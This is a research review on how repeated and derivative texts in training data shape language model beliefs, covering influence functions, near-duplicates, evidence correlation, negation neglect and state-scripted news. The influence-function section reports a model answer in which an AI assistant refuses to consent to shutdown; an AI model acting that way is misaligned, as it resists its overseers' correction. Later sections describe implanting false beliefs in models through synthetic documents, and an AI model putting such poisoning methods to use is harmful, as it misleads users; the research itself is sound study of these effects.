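Some of the similarity between the gradients of a text and its translation may come from their shared subject, since the study compared them with random pairs of web pages, which share neither subject nor meaning. An article that blames farm machinery for the towns' decline might also have a gradient fairly similar to that of a railway review, simply because both are about the same towns. The study didn't test such pairs. It also didn't test reviews or summaries, which are probably less aligned with their source than a translation is, since they leave out most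 of its content.

### Larger models draw on texts with a shared theme

Earlier evidence for the same trend comes from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how much the probability of a particular answer would change if developers added a particular text to the training data. In simplified form:

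influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(text)

Each g is a gradient of the loss, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss much on other training text. Without H, the formula would measure how closely the two gradients align, much as Kazdan and colleagues did.

Grosse and colleagues studied models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million training passages for those that most influenced certain answers. In one answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The most influential passages for the smallest model shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One concerned an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage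 was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its human crew to stay, and another influential passage described a man trying to survive in a desert.

A second answer gave a plan for making many paperclips, after a user had asked the model to think like a superintelligent agent. For the smallest model, one highly influential passage was just the word "paper" repeated. For the largest, nearly all the most influential passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues this one goal at humanity's expense. The researchers found no near-identical sentences in the training data, so the model seems to have learned the scenario from texts that described it in different words. A framing might spread in much the same way, although here the user's request had invited that kind of answer.

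Influence across languages also grew with model size. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two English answers, then translated the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence rose steadily in larger ones.

To test rewording, Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They measured how much different sentences influenced a model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with his name. Rewordings kept their influence if they preserved the meaning and put the name after the office. If the name came first, most of the influence disappeared. By analogy, "The towns emptied because the railway closed" should have more influence on an answer about why the towns emptied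 than "The railway closed, and the towns emptied". If a book has many reviews, the training data would probably contain both orders.

Influence was also spread over many passages. An influence of 1 would multiply an answer's probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases the researchers plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers infer that the model learned these answers from many texts together, which must be true if the claim about restatement is right.

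But these are estimates, and other researchers have found problems with them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report poor results in most of the settings they tried. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the method by retraining small models without the texts relevant to a fact or a grammatical pattern. On average, the method gave higher scores to the relevant texts. But for facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

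The method may also underestimate the influence of groups of similar texts. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that it can miss redundancy when researchers would see an effect only by removing a whole group of sentences. Removing one of the 200 railway texts might change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even if together they determined the answer.

Shared wording still matters in capable models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that word overlap affects internal representations throughout a model's layers, even when the model was trained to compare meanings. But small models do not depend on wording alone. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 1 billion parameters in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*.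 They found that only 11% of the 100 most influential documents were also among the 100 that best matched the wording of the question and answer.

### Near neighbours in large collections

More capable models usually train on more text, which contains more documents with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues compared the growth of near neighbours in FineWeb-Edu with a simple baseline. If documents were spread evenly through a space with d dimensions, the average gap between a document and its nearest neighbour (1 minus their cosine similarity) would follow a power law:

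gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

Under a power law in 20 dimensions, a collection 100 times as large would have gaps about 37% smaller. In the largest samples, the real gaps were much smaller than a power law predicted. In Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, this departure appeared in a sample about ten times smaller, which suggests that its texts are less varied.

Sampling may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a document has one near-duplicate in the full collection of 192 million. A sample of 1 million that contains the document has about a 0.5% chance of also containing the near-duplicate, while a sample of 100 million has a 52% chance. Many pairs would therefore appear only in the larger samples. The synthetic collection is less than a quarter of the size, so a sample of any given size would include both documents in a pair more than four times as often, which could account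 for some of the tenfold difference. This sampling effect doesn't matter to a developer who trains on a whole collection, since the training data then includes every pair.

The results also depend on the embedding model. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for preparing web data, notes that the same cosine similarity can mean quite different degrees of resemblance in different models. Its developers still found large groups of similar documents after removing texts with matching word sequences. Some groups held hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst case 99.96% of the documents in a group were duplicates. Such extreme groups are more likely to consist of templated text than book reviews.

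### Exact repeats as a stand-in

Kazdan and colleagues also wanted to know whether semantic duplicates harm training. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognize such duplicates, so they used exact repeats instead. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, returning each document to the pool so that it could be drawn again.

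A small pool did little harm to the smallest models, but the damage grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested only small models could therefore underestimate how much repetition would harm a large one. The researchers describe the damage with a formula:

relative increase in loss ≈ a C^β K^(−γ)

C is the amount of computation, K is the number of distinct documents, and a, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. The formula predicted the models' losses with an average error of 0.77%. When the researchers estimated K from the similarity of nearest neighbours instead of using the true number, the error was 0.90%. A developer might use such an estimate to judge how repetitive a corpus is.

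The researchers call exact repeats a pessimistic substitute for semantic duplicates, so 200 reviews would probably do less harm than 200 copies.

### How a shared framing adds up

To explain their results, Kazdan and colleagues divide a text's gradient into three parts. One is common to all texts, another is shared by texts with the same meaning, and the rest is specific to the individual text. The same division can show how a framing might accumulate, if we assume that reviews with the same framing also share part of their gradients. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

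Leave out the part common to all texts and scale what remains to a length of 1. Let ρ be the shared fraction, measured by squared length. The shared part of one text then has length √ρ, and the peculiar part has length √(1 − ρ). Over n texts, the shared parts add up in full, while the peculiar parts partly cancel, like the quirks of independent examples in the simple regression model of repetition:

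shared total = n√ρ

peculiar total ≈ √n · √(1 − ρ)

The table gives the totals for ρ = 0.3.

| Number of texts | Shared total | Peculiar total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 110 | 12 |

In a single review, the reviewer's style, choice of facts and other individual features have a larger effect than the shared framing. Over 200 reviews, the shared framing has about nine times the combined effect of those individual features. Even if ρ were only 0.05, it would have about three times their effect. A framing can therefore have a strong combined effect even when it is only a small part of each text's gradient.

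Position B's 20 texts also share a framing, since all blame farm machinery. With the same ρ, their shared total is 11, a tenth of position A's. Their authors worked independently, but this isn't a factor in the calculation and could even reduce the texts' effect. Twenty reporters who each chose their own angle might share less of a framing than 20 reviewers of the same book, and with ρ = 0.15 their shared total would be only 7.7.

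These totals treat every gradient as if the model's parameters stayed the same, but the shared part shrinks as the model learns it. Imagine a model that has to complete "The towns emptied because of" with either the railway or farm machinery. Let p be the probability it gives to the railway. Under cross-entropy loss, each railway text raises the model's score for the railway in proportion to 1 − p, and each farm machinery text lowers it in proportion to p. At p = 0.5, the 200 railway texts push with a total force of 100 and the 20 farm machinery texts with a force of 10. The two forces balance when:

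200(1 − p) = 20p

p = 200/220 ≈ 0.91

The railway texts stop adding to the model's preference once it matches their share of the 220 documents. This share, which limits the growth in the table, is calculated by counting every text equally, regardless of where it came from.

Real training is more complicated, because a model may learn to predict the railway explanation in book reviews and the other explanation in local news, and it may forget texts it was trained on early. It could also learn to give less weight to texts that depend on a single source, but that is a separate question.

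### How much independent evidence the texts contain

To judge whether 91% is too much, we need an estimate of how much evidence the 200 texts contain. Suppose each text gives an estimate of how much of the towns' decline the railway closures caused, with some error. If the historian misread the station records, every reviewer who relied on the book will repeat the mistake. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two texts, and σ² the variance of one text's error. The average of n texts then has an error variance of:

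σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent texts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent documents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.9, position A's 200 texts count as 200/180.1, or about 1.1 independent documents. Position B's 20 texts came from separate inquiries, so their r is 0 and they still count as 20. The next table shows position A's count at different values of r.

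| r among position A's texts | Effective number for A | A's share, with 20 for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 67 | 77% |
| 0.045 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation between texts removes most of the value of having many of them. If the correlation r is 0.1, any number of texts counts for at most ten independent documents. Position A keeps its lead only if r is below about 0.045, which would require nearly all the reviewers to have done their own research.

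The last column counts every independent document equally, so it is not the probability that position A is right. A book based on ten years in the archives may be stronger evidence than several short local reports. Position B's reporters may also have shared a source, such as a farmers' union. If r were 0.3 on both sides, A would have 3.3 effective documents and B 3.0, so the evidence would be almost even despite the tenfold difference in the number of documents.

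The correlation r is easy to confuse with the gradient fraction ρ, because Kazdan and colleagues have a formula of the same form with ρ in place of r. For 200 texts with one meaning and ρ = 0.3, their formula gives an effective number of 3.3 independent training signals. The texts therefore offer the model little variety, but their combined effect isn't necessarily small, since the shared part of their gradients still adds up 200 times.

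The two quantities can also vary separately, so we can't determine r by measuring gradients. Two reporters who independently discover that machines replaced farm workers may write texts with similar gradients, though their evidence has different origins. An English and a French review of the railway book may have dissimilar gradients in a weak model, though both rely on the same research.

Popularity justifies extra weight when the people who repeat a claim have checked it. Suppose 40 of the 199 derivative texts come from writers who each examined different station records and confirmed the book's account, while the other 159 only repeat it. A reader who knew which texts were which could count the book and its repeaters as one source and add the 40 checks, giving 41 independent sources. That is about twice as many as position B has, so A's share would be 67%.

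A simple average of all 200 texts would make little use of those checks, because the book and its 159 repetitions would dominate it. The effective number would be only 1.6. The model that completes the sentence about the towns would give the railway a probability of 91% whether 40 writers had examined the records or none had.

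## Whether models discount repeated, disputed or denied claims

The 91% figure assumes that a model counts every text equally. A model might instead learn to give less weight to texts with a common origin, to unreliable sources, or to claims that a writer repeats only to reject. People have to make the same judgments when they follow the news, and psychologists have measured how well they do it.

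### How people treat a common origin

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some participants read four articles that predicted continued growth, each citing a different expert, and one that disagreed. Others read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

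Four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the baseline, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants could usually pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. The table shows the rise over the baseline in this and three later experiments.

| What participants read | Four sources | One source cited four times |
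|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| The economic news, with a question about its sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Readers of the economic news might reasonably have assumed that four journalists had checked the expert's credentials. Readers of the student essays were less likely to assume such checks, since the students had no expertise and all the essays on one side gave the same six facts. In a further experiment, half the participants said beforehand that they would find independent sources more believable. Even in this group of about 80 people, one source cited four times raised agreement by 14 points. Four sources raised it by 20 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

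The bear story shows that people can discount repetition when it is obvious that only one person saw what happened. The cause of rural decline is more like an economic forecast, because nobody can observe it directly.

Economists call a similar mistake correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate a hidden number from four computers' estimates. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Suppose the first computer gives 200 and the others give 100 each. The best answer is the average of the four, 125. But the second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average 162.5 because the first estimate is included in every number.

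A score of 0 means that a participant fully corrected for the common origin, and a score of 1 means no correction. The median was 0.68 in Enke and Zimmermann's main experiment, equivalent to an answer of about 150 in the example, and 0.05 for people who saw the original estimates. Nearly doubling the pay lowered the median only to 0.65, but a simpler version of the task lowered it to 0. This suggests that people often neglect a common origin because correcting for it is hard, not because they think repetition is good evidence.

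Later studies of consensus have had mixed results. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Confidence rose at first whether the posts cited one expert or several, then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but kept rising for those who saw new ones. The paper also describes a study by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. Human readers therefore discount repetition to some extent, but unevenly and often too little.

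### Conflicting texts in a prompt

The easiest way to test a model is to put the conflicting texts in its prompt. This shows how the model weighs texts it can compare side by side, but not how it learns from them in training, where two reviews of the same book may be billions of tokens apart.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Each table named an invented source. The models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last.

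Repetition reversed this ranking. When the government's table appeared once and a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured the user's version, even though both copies named the same user. Repeating the table shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average, or 34 when the two copies named different users. A single table that listed two users as its sources shifted them by only 6 points. The models responded mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim.

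Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking. Giving one small model extra training and an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were exact copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which used different models and materials, reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions.

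Some newer models do much better when the prompt explains how the texts are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, asked models to judge a yes-or-no question from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly. The table compares the weight three agreeing reports from one source should get with the weight Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, gave them, where one independent report has a weight of 1.

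| Correlation between one source's reports | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

At a correlation of 1, the second and third reports add no information, but Haiku still gave the three almost as much weight as would be correct for three independent reports. Two larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were within 0.002 of the correct weight at both intermediate correlations. Part of the difference may be because they also had reasoning turned on, while Haiku did not. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, gave agreeing reports too little weight at the intermediate correlations.

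Real documents rarely state how strongly they depend on one another. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to infer this from descriptions of medical trials. One example began with the main report of a migraine drug trial. When asked which of two further papers came from a different trial, the model was right all ten times. In separate conversations, it was given the later paper from the original trial and asked to judge the combined evidence. It labelled that paper as independent support all five times. Two other drug examples had the same result.

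GPT-5.5 could therefore recognise a common origin and still fail to allow for it, much like the people who said they preferred independent sources. But the conversations were separate, so the model couldn't see its own correct answer when it weighed the evidence. In two later examples, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four times in five to none. Krishna and colleagues also cite the GroupQA experiment, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

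*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a model reads from the number of origins behind them. No method can always recover the origins from the text alone if two different histories could have produced exactly the same text. For example, a newspaper column that repeats the railway explanation without naming the book might look just like one whose author had studied the towns.

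### Contradictory training data

During pretraining, a model learns to discount a false or derivative claim only if doing so helps it predict text. It doesn't compare sources before each change to its parameters.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what models learn when true and false answers are equally common. The training data had 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The errors were random in one version of the data and followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem in another. The models were trained from scratch on this data, so they had no other information about mathematics.

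Measuring their preference takes some care. Suppose an error could take any of 12 forms. A model that simply matched the training frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each possible wrong answer about 4%. It would win every comparison with a single wrong answer, even though it had no overall preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

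share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that matches frequencies gets a share of 50%. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model parameters | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct answers, and only when the errors were random. Small models also give some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so their low figures aren't evidence that they preferred errors. The figures for the false rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities.

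An earlier version of the study relied on comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. The correct answer won 47% of those comparisons when the training data used one false rule and 79% when it used two, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48%. Krestnikov no longer presents the result as evidence that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress.

Larger models could also learn regular errors. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 5 points above 50% when the choice of error was unpredictable, but about 7 points below 50% when the choice followed a pattern the models could learn. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific false answer in the data, because the models spread the remaining probability over other wrong answers. The 86-million-parameter model still favored the correct answer,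 with a share of 55.6%, when the regular error was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution.

Reporters who investigate the towns separately will probably make different mistakes, while a mistake in the railway book will recur in its reviews and look like a regular pattern. Krestnikov's results suggest that a model might filter out the reporters' scattered errors but learn the historian's repeated one.

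The analogy is limited because these models were small and the mathematics had checkable answers. A large model trained on the whole web might have learned enough about railways and farming that one explanation fits less well with the rest of its training data. The experiment also used competing answers equally often, while the railway explanation appears in ten times as many texts as its rival. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Kang and Choi (2023) suggesting that models resolve conflicting claims partly by how often each occurs.

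### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn that some kinds of text are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings as tags. In the first round of fine-tuning, one tag marked text that helped the model answer other training questions, and another marked text that did not. In later fine-tuning, the model made more use of new text that carried the first tag.

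Training can change how much a model learns from a text, depending on signs of where the text came from. Through the same process, a model could in principle learn that statements in archival histories fit the rest of its training data better than statements in opinion columns do.

When Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs in a model, they varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and respected, fictional but believable, or missing. This made no difference to how strongly the trained model held the beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

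The two results are compatible. The tags reliably predicted which text would be useful, so learning what they meant helped the model. The documents about a false fact all agreed with one another, so they contained no conflict between a respected source and an obscure one. A corpus with both railway and farm machinery texts would provide that conflict, but only if the wording indicated which side was more reliable.

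Discounting claims because they share a source is harder still, since a shared source is a relationship between texts. A model would have to connect the reviews of the railway book to notice that they all draw on it. None of these experiments tested whether a model can learn to do this during training.

### Claims that a text denies

Critical reviews usually restate the argument they reject. A reviewer may spend four paragraphs on a book's claim that the branch line closures emptied the towns, and one on why the claim is wrong. A careful reader would treat the review as evidence against the claim.

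Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned a model on documents that presented invented claims but called them false. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, nearly as high as the 92.4% reached with documents that contained no denials. Specific corrections worked better, but belief still rose to 39.9%.

A denial inside the claim itself worked much better. For the railway book, the difference would be between these two versions:

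> The following account is false. The towns emptied because the railway closed.

> The towns did not empty because the railway closed.

The way models learn from text may explain this. In the first version, the second sentence is identical to one in a favourable review, so training on it makes those words more probable in much the same way. The model could learn to expect the sentence only after a warning, but it doesn't have to. In the second version, the word "not" is part of the statement the model learns to predict.

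If the result applies to book reviews, a hostile review could strengthen a model's belief in the view it attacks. This would be most likely if the reviewer summarised the book at length and kept the criticism separate. A review that argued throughout that farm machinery caused the decline, and mentioned the railway only to say that it did not, would be less likely to have this effect.

This comparison may be limited in three ways. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented claims, whereas most reviews appear in pretraining data, along with much other writing on the same subject. Attributing the text to a known fiction author or a credible expert may also reduce the effect. Finally, 88.6% and 92.4% are both close to the maximum, which can hide a difference in how much a model learns from each document. A denial might halve the effect of one document and still make little difference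 after enough documents.

Unlike a bare statement that something is false, the reviews in the railway example give reasons and offer another cause, so they may work more like specific corrections. Even so, a text that retained 42% of the book's effect would still increase belief in the book's argument rather than reduce it.

Related evidence on attribution comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on short reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. The models then chose answers that fitted this belief more often, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the increase depended on how the researchers presented the same sentences:

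| Presentation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own record of its thoughts | 13.8 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam removed only a quarter of the effect. Phrases such as "the author argues" might similarly weaken what a model learns from a review without cancelling it. But these beliefs were about the self, and the formats differed in more than attribution, so the figures don't directly apply to a claim about railways.

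### How deep implanted beliefs go

A model might repeat a claim from its training data but drop it as soon as someone objects. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, most of them in a 70-billion-parameter model, and compared several methods of doing so. The claims ranged from plausible recent events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another league, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

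Models usually kept beliefs learned from synthetic documents even when those beliefs were challenged. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles reduced belief only slightly. The model also tended to keep its beliefs through a four-turn debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning did not consistently lower belief. The model sometimes recalled that people usually bake cakes at 350°F and still concluded that 450°F was best.

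False claims placed only in the prompt produced much weaker beliefs than training did. The model used the claims in tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap by fine-tuning a model on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about. In some tests, the resulting beliefs came close to those from training on each fact separately, but in others they fell short. This is another reason not to assume that a model treats repeated texts the same way in training and in a prompt.

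Beliefs implanted through synthetic documents were less secure when they contradicted basic knowledge. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements using a model's internal activity. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A framing of rural decline may be closer to the plausible claims the classifiers missed than to a false law of gravity, since it needn't contradict anything the model knows well.

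With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a wider range of document types had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the false claim in indirect tasks. For plausible claims, training on far fewer documents and repeating them more often did not weaken belief. For one implausible claim, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%, although the amount of training was the same.

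These results are hard to apply to one book because so much text was needed. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The 199 texts derived from the railway book, at 800 words each, would come to only about 200,000 tokens, or 1.2 million with five AI rewrites of each at the same length. A model with no settled view of the towns might need less text than one that had to give up an existing belief. But in ordinary pretraining, those texts would be mixed with far more other text than in this experiment.

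## Scripted news as a test on political subjects

A government can have one text restated far more often than most authors can. China's Publicity Department and other central bodies send newspapers scripts on political subjects. The newspapers print articles based on them, and other websites copy passages or phrases. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this text from training data to chatbots' answers in six studies, published in *Nature* in May as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Scripted news is the closest real case to the claim about restatement, though scripted articles share much more wording with one another than book reviews do.

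### From scripts to training data

The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One had 530,694 articles that earlier research had identified as probably following government scripts. These appeared in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

The first study searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a deduplicated multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. It compared the five-word sequences in each of 189 million documents with those in the state-coordinated articles, using cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in a text, the formula is:

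similarity = shared sequences / √(A × B)

A and B are the numbers of sequences in the two texts. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match, so two 600-word articles, with 596 sequences each, had to share about 119 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 86% of the pairs involved copying, either between the two articles or from a common source, and the other thought 95% did.

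Two such articles would have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.11, and FineWeb's deduplication settings would flag them as duplicates about three times in ten million. Partial copies like these can therefore survive deduplication, as the second link of the claim requires.

Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders, political bodies or other politically sensitive terms, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%. For documents about soccer and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

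The matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one, but this compares text found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to one.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery maker's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matches shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, often because a web page combined several texts. The researchers think most of the overlap probably comes from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet, rather than from newspapers that had to print the scripts.

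The 3.1 million matches are therefore not a count of texts derived from scripts. A local official might use a stock phrase without reading any scripted article. The method also misses texts that restate a script in different words, which matter most for the claim.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial models, so the second study looked for traces of it in the text that models could recite. The researchers selected the 1,000 phrases, each 20 words long, that were most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and about as many characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as memorized if the number of edits needed to turn it into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

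Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict. In CulturaX, 44% of the other phrases had an opening that always led to the same ending, compared with 6% of the state-coordinated phrases.

These results make it likely that the models trained on such text. They don't show how much of it the models memorized, because the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorized.

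### Training a model on scripted articles

The third study tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers. The researchers started with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
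- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, without documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Each version then had the same short post-training, almost entirely in English. The researchers asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the original Llama model with only the post-training. A rate of 50% would mean no difference.

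After 6,400 scripted examples, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so they totalled no more than 3.3 million. That is within the range of 1 to 5 million tokens that Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant a false belief.

The next table summarises how each version answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples.

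| Additional training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The difference was less clear for other questions. All four versions answered that Chinese local elections were fair, though the original model added "to a certain extent" and the model trained on unscripted news also described unfair rules.

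All three sets of text made answers more favourable, so some of the effect probably came from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects, so the subject alone doesn't explain the result. Identical reprints don't explain it either, because the researchers had deduplicated both sets of news. However, the researchers matched articles by topics as broad as "local politics", so a scripted article and its unscripted counterpart could be about different events.

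The setup may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents tend to influence a model more, and here the news came after all the other pretraining text. The model's training also included little other Chinese text to offset the news. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, all three sets had a smaller effect. Commercial assistants go through much longer post-training in many languages, which might weaken the effect further. However, the main result held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

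Scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. What this model learned seems to have depended partly on shared wording. A larger model might carry more of the content over to unrelated languages, since Grosse and colleagues found that influence across languages grew with model size.

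The experiment supports the part of the third link about cumulative learning, because many articles with similar messages changed the model's answers. It can't show whether the articles' common origin mattered. Scripted articles may have had more effect than other news because they praised the government more, because their phrasing was more uniform or because many of them restated the same scripts. None of the three sets varied the number of rewrites while holding the source fixed, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

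### Asking the same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in Chinese, they should be more favourable to China's government when asked about it in Chinese. To test this, the fourth study compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated so that nine research assistants saw both in one language. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

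Tests with AI judges gave similar results for other models, and the gap was wider in larger ones. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with 952 questions and requests that real users had written about Xi or the Communist Party.

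The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so text in the language should come mostly from one media system. The researchers asked about each country's politics in its own language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. Where it was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The models tested have since been retired, but a rerun on GPT-5.5 with 38 countries showed the same relationship.

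When the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, which makes a general language effect less likely. But answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were still somewhat more favourable to China than answers in English were.

These comparisons are correlational, and they don't isolate the effect of repetition. Media control also removes criticism, so a model could favour a government because its training data has few critical texts in that language, even if no message was repeated unusually often. Writers in some countries may hold favourable views independently of the state, and developers can influence answers directly. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the researchers' prompts, in both languages.

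Waight and colleagues argue that state influence explains the results of their six studies better than any alternative, though no single study is decisive. They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training data and is used mainly in one country. A smaller study of vaccination schedules suggests that public health agencies can influence models in the same way, so such influence need not make models' answers misleading.

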